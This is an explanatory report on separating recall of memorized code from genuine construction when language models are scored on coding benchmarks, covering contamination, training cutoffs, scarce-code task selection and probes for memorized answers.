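# Telling recall from construction when language models are tested on familiar and novel coding tasks

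## What a coding score mixes together

Developers and researchers compare large language models using coding benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks that are graded automatically. The result is usually a single percentage. A model can earn that percentage by writing out answers it saw in training, by knowing the idea behind a solution and working out the code, or by working out both. Anyone who wants to predict how the model will do on software that nobody has written yet needs to know which of these happened, and they can't learn that from the percentage alone.

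### How a coding test works

Much of the current design goes back to HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021). Each prompt gave a function's name, its inputs and a description of what it should do, and the model wrote the body. A grading program then ran the code on known inputs and compared the results with the correct ones, using an average of 7.7 checks per problem. The researchers graded this way because many different programs can do the same job. They found that similarity to the text of a reference solution was a poor guide to correctness, since wrong programs often scored higher on it than correct ones.

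Later tests use whole software projects. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. The model gets the text of a bug report or request, along with the project's code from before the fix, and has to produce a change to that code. Some of the checks fail on the old code and should pass on the repaired code, while others check that the change broke nothing else. Evaluators call these checks hidden tests because the model has no access to them. The pass rate is the share of tasks on which the submitted code passes all the hidden tests. The reference implementation is the existing program from which the test's makers built a task or its checks, in this case the human programmer's fix.

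In the simplest setting, the model answers once and the tests grade that answer. An agent is a model with tools that let it run its code, read the error messages and revise before submitting. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, compared the two settings on 17 tasks from finite element analysis, a method engineers use to calculate how structures bend and vibrate. They gave each model five attempts at each task and used the results to estimate Pass@3, the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³, the chance that all three do. When Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, its Pass@3 rose from 90.6% to 96.5% and its Pass³ from 65.9% to 77.1%. The gains varied with the model and the agent software, and some results got worse.

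The choice of measure matters as much as the setting. If m of n attempts at a task succeed, Chen and colleagues estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts, called Pass@k, as 1 − C(n−m, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n. If three of five programs succeed, those same five programs give a single-attempt rate of 60%, a Pass@3 of 100% and a Pass³, the estimated chance that three attempts all succeed, of 10%.

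### Recitation, retrieval and construction

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from one point in a network to every other point, as long as no link has a negative length. It keeps a provisional distance for each point. At each step it takes the unsettled point with the smallest provisional distance, marks that distance as final, and checks whether going through this point shortens the route to its neighbours. The algorithm is in the textbooks, and published code for it is widely available.

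Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) ask what a model is doing when it writes a well-known algorithm. Their paper, *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, introduces AlgoREval, a benchmark of such algorithms, but the distinctions they draw are useful well beyond it. This report uses "construction" for what they call synthesizing.

Recitation means reproducing stored code nearly word for word. A model is reciting if it writes out a popular tutorial's version of Dijkstra's algorithm with the tutorial's variable names and comments. Retrieval means rebuilding a known solution from memory in new wording or a new form. A model asked for the algorithm in Rust, with the network given as a table of distances, may not have been trained on that exact program, but it can write one from the steps it has learned. Construction means working out a solution whose code the model has not learned. To construct Dijkstra's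 algorithm, a model would have to derive that a route through a farther point can't shorten the distance to the nearest unsettled point, since no link has negative length, and build the loop from there. This case is nearly hypothetical, because any model trained on much public code has encountered the algorithm many times.

Maveli and colleagues expect recitation to fail as soon as the stored text is missing, retrieval to weaken as the requested form differs more from what the model saw in training, and construction to fail on problems that are too new.

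In practice, there is no sharp line between retrieval and construction. Suppose the route-finding task adds a fuel tank, so that a route is legal only if the car never runs out of fuel. A model can retrieve Dijkstra's loop and still have to work out that it should now track pairs of place and remaining fuel. Its answer combines retrieval and construction, in proportions that vary with each further change to the task. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) came to a similar view after measuring how sharply the answers of eight code models got worse under small changes to the input. It describes memorization and generalization as a spectrum, on which a model may partly memorize a pattern. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (2024) divides even exact copying into three types, with different factors behind each.

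An evaluator therefore has to define the boundary between recall and construction and state that definition. As Maveli and colleagues concede about their own results, evaluators can't tell from the finished code which one occurred, because a retrieved program and a constructed one can be identical.

### Contamination and the training cutoff

Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or answers in a model's training data. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before an exam, which helps them do better than students who never saw them, even if they don't memorize the answers. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand because their models learned from code on GitHub, which already held solutions to existing problem sets.

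That protection did not last. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) reports matches for 12.2% of HumanEval's solutions in one public training collection and 18.9% in another, and models did significantly better where they had seen similar solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models (models before the training that turns them into assistants) a test problem and let them keep writing after the answer. Some continued with the next problems in the test, which were not in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval's tasks together with their reference implementations, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base 9.1%, and Tencent's Hy3-preview-Base 6.7%.

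Tests on real projects have the same problem. OpenAI found that models from three companies, including its own, could each reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task text for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. It stopped reporting scores on that benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It has since withdrawn that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because it estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken.

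Finding a task in the training data doesn't show how much contamination raised a model's score. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect directly, using new tasks whose correct answers depended on private information. Singh trained pairs of add-ons to a model, with each group of tasks in the training data of one add-on but not the other. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of task. In other settings, the effect could be larger if a benchmark appears thousands of times in ordinary training data, or smaller if the model could solve the tasks without having seen them.

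The simplest way to avoid contamination is to use tasks published after a model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing written entered its training data. The cutoff also limits which ideas a model can have learned. In April 2025 *Breaking the Sorting Barrier for Directed Single-Source Shortest Paths* (2025) presented the first method to beat Dijkstra's time bound on sparse directed networks, which have few links, all of them one-way. For n points and m links, the time grows as m·log^(2/3) n instead of m + n·log n. A model with a 2024 cutoff could not have learned this method in training, but one with a 2026 cutoff may have learned it well. In September 2026 *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) followed with a faster method for networks whose links run both ways.

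A model may still be able to recall the solution to a problem written after its training data was collected. For example, someone could write a problem today about couriers and toll roads that can be solved with Dijkstra's algorithm, which is decades old.

### Three properties of a task

Evaluators easily confuse the properties of a task that affect whether a model can recall a solution with those that affect how well it does without one.

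Conceptual familiarity is how well a model has already learned what a task requires and how to solve it in principle. Available implementations are published code for the task, in the required form, that the model could have learned from. For example, Python versions of Dijkstra's algorithm make the idea familiar, but they are not available implementations for a task that requires another language. Implementation difficulty is how hard it is to write correct code for the task once you know the solution idea.

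Familiarity and published code usually go together, since people write about what they program. They can still come apart, as these four tasks show.

| | Many implementations | Few or no implementations |
|---|---|---|
| **High familiarity** | Dijkstra's algorithm in Python | Dijkstra's algorithm in a programming language that appeared after the model's training cutoff |
| **Low familiarity** | `fruit_distribution`, a HumanEval task | The September 2026 shortest-path method, for a model with an earlier cutoff |

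The lower left corner is the hardest to fill. In `fruit_distribution`, the function receives a phrase such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and a total of 19, and must return the number of mangoes, which is 8. No textbook covers this task, but it appears in copies of HumanEval, and both ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base and MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced the task and its code, including the misspelling "examble". The example is imperfect because only the request is unfamiliar. Once you have read the prompt, the method is plain subtraction.

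The tests for the lower right corner are easy to get wrong. Dijkstra's algorithm returns the same distances as the 2026 method, only more slowly. If the hidden tests check only distances, a model can pass with the familiar algorithm, and the task belongs back in the top left. The tests would have to force the new method, perhaps by counting the comparisons the program makes.

Implementation difficulty varies separately from all this. A version of Dijkstra's algorithm that scans a plain list for the nearest point takes a dozen lines or so. The version that reaches the textbook time bound uses the same search but needs a more elaborate store for the provisional distances, such as a Fibonacci heap, which is longer and much easier to get wrong. Hamdi and colleagues built this kind of variation into their tasks. In one, the model must write a program that calculates how a thin plate bends, and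 it is given all five supporting functions, one, or none. The required function stays the same, but the model has to write more code when it is given fewer supporting functions.

Versions like these are close to what evaluators call paired tasks, two versions of one problem that differ only in the feature under study. They don't quite fit that definition, because the supporting functions also contain information about the method, so removing them takes away some knowledge along with the finished code.

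### Why one pass rate fits many mixtures

Let r be the share of tasks for which the model recalls a solution, a its success rate on those tasks, and c its success rate on the remaining tasks, where it has to construct one. The pass rate s is then

s = r·a + (1 − r)·c

Two models can both score 70% on a test of 100 tasks in different ways. The first recalls solutions to 50 tasks, gets 45 of them right, and constructs correct solutions to 25 of the other 50, so r = 0.5, a = 0.9 and c = 0.5. The second recalls solutions to only 20 tasks, gets 18 right, and constructs correct solutions to 52 of the other 80, so r = 0.2, a = 0.9 and c = 0.65. On new tasks where neither model can recall anything, the formula predicts 50% for the first and 65% for the second, provided the new tasks are about as hard as the ones for which each model had to construct solutions before.

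Many other combinations fit the same score. With s at 70% and a at 90%, c can be anything from 70% (the model recalls nothing) down to zero (it recalls seven ninths of the tasks and fails all the others). If a can vary too, even c = 100% fits, since the model could recall wrong solutions to 30% of the tasks and construct correct ones for the rest. The score gives only one equation for three unknowns, r, a and c. More tasks of the same kind would make the estimate of s more precise but would not separate the unknowns, so the evaluator needs a separate measurement of r, or a set of tasks on which r is known to be near zero.

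*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a real pair of this kind. MiMo-V2.5-Base averaged 80.01 and Hy3-preview-Base averaged 79.86 over 20 benchmarks, not all of them about code. When the researchers recomputed the averages with every leaked item marked wrong, MiMo-V2.5-Base lost 5.0 points and Hy3-preview-Base lost 1.3.

The adjusted scores are good evidence of contamination but poor evidence about construction, because marking the leaked tasks wrong leaves (1 − r)·c, not c. On HumanEval, MiMo-V2.5-Base fell from 98.78 to 25.76. But the researchers found no leak for only 26.2% of the tasks, and 25.76 divided by 26.2 means the model passed about 98% of those. (This is approximate, since the published score is the best over several prompt formats.) The model may be able to construct short Python functions that reliably, or it may have recalled many of those tasks too. The researchers counted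 a leak only when the model wrote out the full prompt and the reference code, so they would miss a solution that it remembered in other words.

The formula is also limited because it treats every task as either recalled or not recalled, when recall can be partial. A model may remember the main loop of Dijkstra's algorithm but have to work out how to list the points along the route. That task belongs partly to a and partly to c, and counting passes can't show how much belongs to each. The problem is worse with agents, because a run can begin with a remembered draft and, after several error messages, end with code the model worked out itself.

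A recalled solution can also be wrong, so a is not necessarily close to 1. On well-known algorithms in Python and JavaScript, Maveli and colleagues found that the most common failure was code that ran without errors but returned the wrong answer. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents rebuild whole software projects from a specification, provides similar evidence on a larger scale. Three models produced code that overlapped with the original project by more than half on 24 to 30 of 186 tasks, measured in runs of twelve code tokens (the small units into which a program splits text). Even that much overlap far from guaranteed that the code passed.

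Running the code does not always expose such errors. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 agent runs that ended in a wrong submission, and in 28.5% of them the agent's own tests contained the same mistake as its program. They did not trace where the mistakes came from, but a misremembered formula would have this effect if the agent used it in both the program and its tests.

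## Choosing tasks whose idea is known but whose code is scarce

To measure construction, an evaluator needs tasks for which a model knows the idea but has learned no code. Such tasks take work to find. Whether an evaluation needs them depends on the claim its score should support, so the evaluator should write down that claim before choosing tasks.

### Whether recall should count as ability

If the claim is that a model will help a company's programmers with their ordinary work, recall is part of the ability being tested. Most of what they ask for resembles existing code, and a programmer who needs Dijkstra's algorithm in Go doesn't care whether the model remembered it or derived it. Maveli and colleagues take this position for well-known algorithms. They treat overlap with the training data as a precondition of their benchmark and test how faithfully a model reproduces what it has learned.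 *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also counts whatever a model learned in training as part of its capability.

Developers could take this further and keep adding common tasks to the training data until little ordinary work falls outside it. A model might then handle new problems badly and still serve nearly all its users. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this as a valid objection to their own research. They add that even combining known solutions perfectly may not be equivalent in practice to handling new problems.

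A score earned by recall would be misleading as evidence for a claim about work without precedent, such as a method from next year's research. Liu, Ma and colleagues write in *ARBench*, "What LLMs cannot implement from scratch, they do not understand." They argue that a model that has only memorized library calls may be unable to adapt an algorithm when the requirements change.

To test how far the benefit of familiar-looking training data extends, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on rewritten versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves but stayed flat on TrueDetective, a related test. The model seems to have learned MuSR rather than a general skill, although TrueDetective is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on it throughout. For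 short Python functions, some of the gain did carry over to another test. Training on rewritten versions of half the problems in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, raised accuracy on the other half by 7.2 points and raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%.

It helps to know how much the model recalls, whichever position the evaluator takes. The model in the earlier example scores 70% overall, with 90% on the tasks it recalls and 50% on the rest. It would succeed on 86% of the tasks at a company where it recalls nine tenths of them, and on 54% where it recalls one tenth.

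### Checking that the model knows the idea

An evaluator who needs scarce-code tasks has to estimate how familiar each candidate's concept is, how many implementations are available and how hard it is to implement. For example, a candidate task might ask for a Rust implementation of the Stoer–Wagner algorithm, which finds the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two.

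The evaluator first asks the model to explain the method without writing code, and grades the answer against a list of essential steps. For Stoer–Wagner, the answer should say that the algorithm builds up a set of points, each time adding the point whose links to the set have the greatest total weight. Once every point is in, it records the total weight of the last point's links, merges the last two points and starts again. The smallest total recorded is the weight of the minimum cut. The evaluator should then ask the model to carry out these steps by hand on a network of four or five points, because a model can recite a definition without being able to use it.

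The model has to explain the idea in a separate session, or its explanation will serve as a hint for the coding. The question asking for the explanation shouldn't reveal more than the task does, so if the task describes a problem without naming an algorithm, the question has to leave the name out too. When comparing several models, the evaluator should keep only the tasks whose idea all of them can explain.

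A model can explain a concept correctly without being able to use it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models got 94.2% of the definitions right. But on concepts they had defined correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. These models are old and none of the concepts came from programming, so we can't infer much from these rates about current coding models, but the same kind of failure could occur with algorithms.

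*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) disputes that such explanations are only a facade. The model in the rhyming example also correctly answered that "out" does not rhyme with "soft", so it had the relevant knowledge but did not apply it while writing. So if a model passes the explanation check but fails the coding task, its behaviour doesn't show whether it lacked a working grasp of the idea or had one and didn't use it.

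The check can also underestimate a model's knowledge. *AlgBench* (2026) distinguishes a knowledge gap, where the model lacks a concept, from a brute-force substitution, where it tries every possibility instead of using the efficient method that the prompt requested. A model that makes the second error may still have learned the efficient method, so the evaluator should ask again before dropping the task.

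### Searching for published code

The evaluator has to search for programs in the form the task requires, meaning the same language, input format and permitted libraries. For the Rust task, the evaluator would search code-hosting sites and package collections for "Stoer–Wagner" and for "global minimum cut", the problem that algorithm solves. The evaluator would then record how many independent programs would pass the hidden tests with only small changes.

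Maveli and colleagues searched GitHub for each of their algorithms in each language, taking ten results per query. Their appendix reports that they found code for 431 of 599 tasks, although the main text says they found some for every task. They excluded RosettaCode and GeeksforGeeks, the two websites that supplied their problems, so code may have existed for the other 168 tasks even though the search found none.

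Giving a task a new name doesn't make its code scarce. Maveli and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, correct descriptions of six graph algorithms together with the right name, a wrong name, an invented name or no name. It succeeded 85–92% of the time whichever name it was given. The model may have recognized the algorithms from their descriptions or simply followed the descriptions.

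Searching for the text of the reference implementation misses many near-copies of a task. *ReMaRL* (2026) reports a near-copy of a HumanEval task in KodCode, a set of training problems. Both ask for the words in a text that contain a given number of consonants. They share a function name and an example, but their solutions differ.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched by meaning instead. They converted test problems and training items into vectors, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are similar. They took the training items nearest to each problem and had another model judge whether learning to solve the item would be enough to solve the problem. The search covered all of Olmo 3's later training data and 1% of its pretraining data. It found at least one match for every MBPP problem and for 75.9% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming-contest site. The nearest item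 was a match for only 28.4% of the Codeforces problems, so an evaluator who checks only the top result will miss most of the problems that have a match. The best of the filters that developers normally use to keep test problems out of training data caught only 6.5% of the matches.

A search of public sources can't cover private training data. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) describes training on 1,700 tasks from collections that experts built for the company Surge AI. Synthetic data cause a different problem, because a model can turn a few public solutions into many more. The training described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) drew on 22,000 past contest problems, and one model learned from 1.2 million examples written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. An evaluator who found three public solutions to one of those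 problems wouldn't know how many the model had seen.

The estimate is therefore a minimum. If even that is too high, the evaluator can require solutions in a different form, as EsoLang-Bench does with obscure programming languages. Alternatively, the evaluator can use ideas newer than the training cutoff and supply them in the prompt, as ResearchCodeBench does with recent papers.

### Estimating how hard the code is to write

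The most direct way to estimate how hard an idea is to implement is to give several programmers a written explanation of it and time them while they code it offline. Without the explanation, their times would include the time spent finding the idea.

Estimating difficulty from a reference solution takes less work. Liu and colleagues measured the number of inputs and the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a program. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports size instead, and the median reference solution in its benchmark changes 471 lines of an existing project. Neither kind of measure is reliable on its own, because a short program can depend on one subtle condition and a long one can be routine.

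The time a task takes people may not show how hard it is for models. Difficulty varies even between models. On the 100 tasks of Vrdoljak and colleagues, the scores of the two best models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a correlation of only 0.42, and on 14 tasks they differed by 40 points or more.

These estimates are still worth making because a set of scarce-code tasks will probably be harder than a set with plenty of code, and a model could score lower on it for that reason alone. Spiesberger and colleagues found matching training items more often for the easier Codeforces problems.

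To guard against this, the evaluator can match each scarce-code task with a plentiful-code task of similar difficulty, using only tasks that the model can explain. Suppose the model passes 80% of the plentiful group and 60% of the scarce group. If it recalls nothing in the scarce group, its success rate at construction, c, is 60%. The 20-point difference is then r·(a − c), the amount recall added to the plentiful group's score. Poor matching would make this estimate inaccurate.

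### AlgoREval as a test of recall

Maveli and colleagues, by contrast, wanted AlgoREval to use algorithms with as much published code as possible, so they took 107 Python problems covering 77 algorithms and expanded them into 599 tasks in seven languages. Each prompt names the algorithm, specifies the function to write and includes one test input. The model passes if its program prints exactly the expected output.

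They tested 15 models, most with 7 to 34 billion parameters (two are closed models of undisclosed size), and report an overall pass rate of 41.2%. In their results table, that is the average for the 13 open models, and the average for all 15 is about 45.5%. Individual models ranged from 12.9% to 88.0%. Size did not explain the differences, since gpt-oss-20B came first and CodeLlama-34B tied for last. All of these models are well behind today's best, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but they show that a model can fail on an algorithm even when many correct versions of it are online.

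Input format also affected pass rates. A program can receive a network as a list of links or as an adjacency matrix, a table with one entry for every pair of points. When Maveli and colleagues switched from the list to the table, pass rates for the same model and algorithm fell by more than 10 percentage points. Converting one format into the other takes only a few lines of code, so implementation difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop. More likely, the models had learned the algorithms largely in the list format. Evaluators who count available implementations should therefore count them separately for each input format.

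Next, Maveli and colleagues tried helping the 13 open models. In one condition they added a hint of up to 20 lines of pseudocode, with notes on data structures and running time. In the other they added up to 80 lines of GitHub code in the right language.

| | No help | Hint | Code from GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 599 tasks | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| 219 tasks with a pass rate below 25% without help | 12.9% | 15.8% | 16.9% |

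They conclude that help is useful only where the model knows little, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They picked the 219 tasks because the models had done badly on them, and scores chosen for being low tend to rise when anything about the prompt changes. The 168 tasks without a search result also received no code in the third condition, which dilutes that condition's effect.

The help was sometimes poor, and better hints might have helped more. The paper prints the hint for Hopcroft–Karp, an algorithm that pairs up the members of two groups. The pseudocode in the hint improves the pairing along one path at a time. It leaves out the step that makes Hopcroft–Karp fast, which is finding many separate shortest paths in each round. The code sample for the same task stops partway through a function.

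AlgoREval has two other limits as a pure test of recall. Maveli and colleagues assume that every model saw every algorithm in training, and they acknowledge that nobody can check this. A failure in Rust may mean the model never learned a Rust version. Each task also has only one test input, so a program that mishandles an empty network, for example, can still pass.

### Taking the libraries away

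In many languages, programmers don't need to write standard algorithms because libraries already contain them. ARBench has 300 machine-learning tasks in which the model can't use such libraries. In one example, the model must fit a straight line to data using only NumPy, a Python package for numerical calculation. If X is the table of inputs and y the list of outputs, the coefficients are θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy. Before running the model's program, the grader replaces its import statements with an approved list, so any program that relies on a forbidden library fails.

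OpenAI's o4-mini did best, with 66.3%. Its results add up to about 85% on the easy tasks, 78% on the medium ones and 27% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that models do well with high-level libraries and struggle without them. However, they report no run with the libraries allowed, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the ban lowered scores. The hard tasks may just need more complicated programs. Running each task with and without the libraries would have settled this.

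Code for these tasks is also unlikely to be scarce. More than half of them, 172, started from textbook exercises and popular GitHub projects such as ML-From-Scratch, a collection of machine-learning algorithms written without the usual libraries. A model may have learned those same programs. The ban also leaves some shortcuts open, since NumPy has a least-squares function that would fit the line in a single call. ARBench removes the library call, but an evaluator who borrows the method would still need to search for published code.

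### Writing optimization programs from scratch

In November 2026, Lv and colleagues gave coding agents a harder test with five optimization problems, in which a program searches a huge number of possible schedules, routes or layouts for a good one. Two are textbook problems and three come from an industrial competition. In one version, the agent received an expert's program and had to improve it. In the other, it received only the problem description, practice data and a tool for checking solutions, and had to write the whole program. The researchers then ran the finished programs on new data. The table shows the average results, and lower is better in every row.

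| Problem and measure | Expert's program | Best agent, improving it | Best agent, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering jobs on a line of machines: time above the reference value | 2.05% | 0.45% | −0.46% |
| Shortest round trip through many cities: length above the best known | 0.014% | 0.014% | 0.40% |
| Cutting glass sheets: material wasted | 5.3% | 5.2% | 18.7% |
| Scheduling power-grid maintenance: risk score | 17,166 | 16,959 | 16,696 |
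| Loading trucks: cost above the best contest entry | 0.42% | −0.29% | 21.7% |

The maintenance and truck figures cover only the cases for which every program always found a valid solution. The round-trip figure for the expert's program comes from its better setting. At the setting the agents received, its trips were 2.24% too long, and changing that one setting improved the results as much as the best agent did.

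Lv and colleagues attribute the pattern to complexity, because the agents could write a strong program from scratch for a relatively simple problem but fell behind on most of the complicated ones. Scarcity of code does not explain the results well. The round-trip problem is among the most heavily programmed in computer science, yet all the from-scratch programs did worse than the expert's. Far less code can exist for the maintenance problem, yet two of the three agents beat the expert on it.

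The study doesn't show what the agents lacked. The expert's round-trip program relies on a published technique called edge assembly crossover. An agent that didn't use it may not have known it, may not have thought of it, or may have judged it too hard to write. Asking each agent beforehand to describe the best available methods would have narrowed down the possible reasons. The comparison with the supplied programs doesn't separate them, because an expert's program contains both the idea and the code. There was also only one development run per agent and problem. The from-scratch agents used Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. GPT-6 Astra took part only in improving the programs for the two textbook problems.

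The grading method made a large difference on truck loading. The agents' three from-scratch programs all produced a valid plan in all 315 runs, while the expert's program did so in 271. Hidden tests that checked only for validity would have scored the agents at 100% and the expert at 86%, even though the best agent's plans were far more expensive than the expert's.

### Writing new tasks

Evaluators can also avoid published solutions by writing the tasks themselves. DeepSWE, a benchmark that Huang, Lee, Tng and Ge introduced in July 2026, has 113 original tasks in 91 existing software projects. According to Vrdoljak and colleagues, none of the requested changes was ever added to the project, so a model can't have learned the solution from the project's history. Huang and colleagues used the task descriptions to write the checks by hand, then had a separate language model audit those checks.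 Every tested model works through the same command-line tool, which removes one source of differences between models.

Vrdoljak and colleagues report that Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored between 71.4% and 72.3% on DeepSWE in early October 2026. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, which also consists of newly written changes to existing projects, the same four models ranged from 32.5% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 67.3% for Claude Opus 5.5.

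These results don't show that the weaker models recall more on DeepSWE, because other explanations are at least as good. Vrdoljak and colleagues selected tasks that were difficult for current models, and their models used different tools. They also give partial credit, but that can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks in 26.6% of its runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 3.0%. As far as these results go, neither benchmark measures recall separately.

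Vrdoljak and colleagues took considerable care to avoid contamination. Task writers could not use any bug that someone had already fixed in public, the agents worked offline without access to later versions of the project, and 76 of the 100 tasks remain private. The team also compared the tasks with almost 500,000 records from 93 public benchmark datasets and found no duplicates. But they acknowledge that the projects themselves are public and probably in the training data, so the benchmark tests problem solving in "familiar-looking code". In one task, the agent must write a check to run before a database change that affects foreign keys, the references from one table to another. The exact change is new, but models have been trained on a lot of code about foreign keys.

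### Why a recent date is not enough

Any task written after the training cutoff can have the same weakness, as the earlier example of couriers and toll roads does. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls this distributional contamination, where the question is new but follows a pattern so common in the training data that the model can answer without the intended reasoning.

Spiesberger and colleagues added rewritten versions of half the MuSR problems to ordinary training data, at about the rate they estimate such near-duplicates occur naturally. By the end of training, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the problems than the same models trained without the additions. Scores on new problems from the same source would presumably rise in the same way.

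Even a new programming contest problem may rely on techniques that a model saw in training. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* tested its system during the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, before the problems were public, so the system can't have learned the answers. But it had trained on contest problems from the past two decades, and contest problems reuse many techniques.

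*InteractBench* (2026) gives the average pass rate of six models on contest problems released after a given year, then moves that year forward. A sharp fall would suggest that the models had memorized the older problems, but the rates changed only gradually. This is some evidence against heavy memorization of one period's problems, though the rates would change just as gradually if the newer problems had equally familiar solutions.

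A model can also come across a task without training on it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists retrieval systems, prompt libraries and repeated development against the same benchmark as ways this can happen. An agent with web access might also look up the answer, so *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) uses tasks designed so that a web search won't find their prompts.

A task's date fully rules out recall only when the solution itself is new. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) presents a method that solves the logic problem 3-SAT in less than exponential time. The method refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the internal Anthropic model that found its core had no implementation to recall.

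## Checking whether the model already holds the answer

Few tasks have a solution as new as the 3-SAT method, so evaluators usually have to test the model itself for stored answers, either before the main test or alongside it. Some checks need only a chat with the model. Others need the probabilities it assigns to a given text, or access to its checkpoints, the copies the developer saves during training.

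### Asking for details the prompt leaves out

A model that has never seen a task can only guess at details that don't follow from the prompt. The evaluator should therefore ask for an arbitrary detail, such as the wording of a comment or the name of a helper function. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) applies this idea to questions about machine learning and finance. It asks models to reconstruct a wrong answer option, because nobody could deduce its exact wording from the question or the correct answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all succeeded much less often on newly generated questions than on existing benchmarks.

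OpenAI automated this kind of questioning for its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the hidden tests. It then had 15 turns to draw details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It could change its questions and instructions, and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A judge model rated how much new information each reply contained. Because GPT-5 could have revealed the answers itself, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks.

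Some of the published examples are more convincing than others. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers. That is hard to explain unless the model had memorized them.

GPT-5.2 received an identifier and part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right file and wrote the condition `if username is None or password is None`, although the prompt didn't mention passwords. OpenAI calls this the exact fix, and the two added lines do match, but GPT-5.2 put them slightly too early in the function and described its answer as approximate.

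Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy package, word for word. However, the human fix deleted those lines, so they belong to the old version of the project, which an agent receives with the task anyway. The reply shows that the model remembered Astropy's code, but it is weak evidence that the model remembered the fix.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks gave strong results. It ran the same procedure on SWE-Bench Pro and found fewer and milder cases. No model produced a complete fix word for word there.

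In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted the tasks that models showed signs of recalling. Human experts gave each model the task's identifier and a small part of the description, then revealed more of it round by round. After each round, the experts checked whether the model had supplied task-specific details that weren't in the prompt. Every model tested showed clear evidence of recall for more than 65% of the tasks, and of recalling the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The 18% figure is more informative because the 65% includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which models can often do for tasks outside any benchmark.

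### How often models can guess the right file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic a project's name and a bug report, without access to the code, and measured how often each model could name a file that the human fix changed. A model can sometimes do this without recalling the fix, because the report may contain the path or the project may name its files after the features in them. Liang and colleagues therefore ran the same test on five other sets of tasks, and also scored the tasks whose descriptions contained no file paths or import statements. The table gives averages over the ten models, calculated from the paper's charts.

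| Set of tasks | Number of tasks | Right file, all tasks | Right file, no path in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 67% | 59% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 200 | 64% | 57% |
| Mostly newer tasks from the same projects | 217 | 50% | 39% |
| Tasks from seven other popular Python projects | 245 | 50% | 37% |
| RefactorBench, on restructuring Python code | 39 | 34% | 33% |
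| A private set of C# tasks | 75 | 25% | 12% |

OpenAI's o3 did best on SWE-bench Verified, with 76%, and got 55% on the seven other projects. (The paper's text gives 53% as the highest score on those projects, but its chart shows 56%, for Claude 4 Opus.)

Liang and colleagues conclude that the models memorized individual benchmark tasks and were also biased towards the projects in SWE-bench. The average scores support the first conclusion better than the second. If familiarity with the SWE-bench projects helped much, the models should have scored higher on newer tasks from those projects than on tasks from other projects, but the scores were almost the same.

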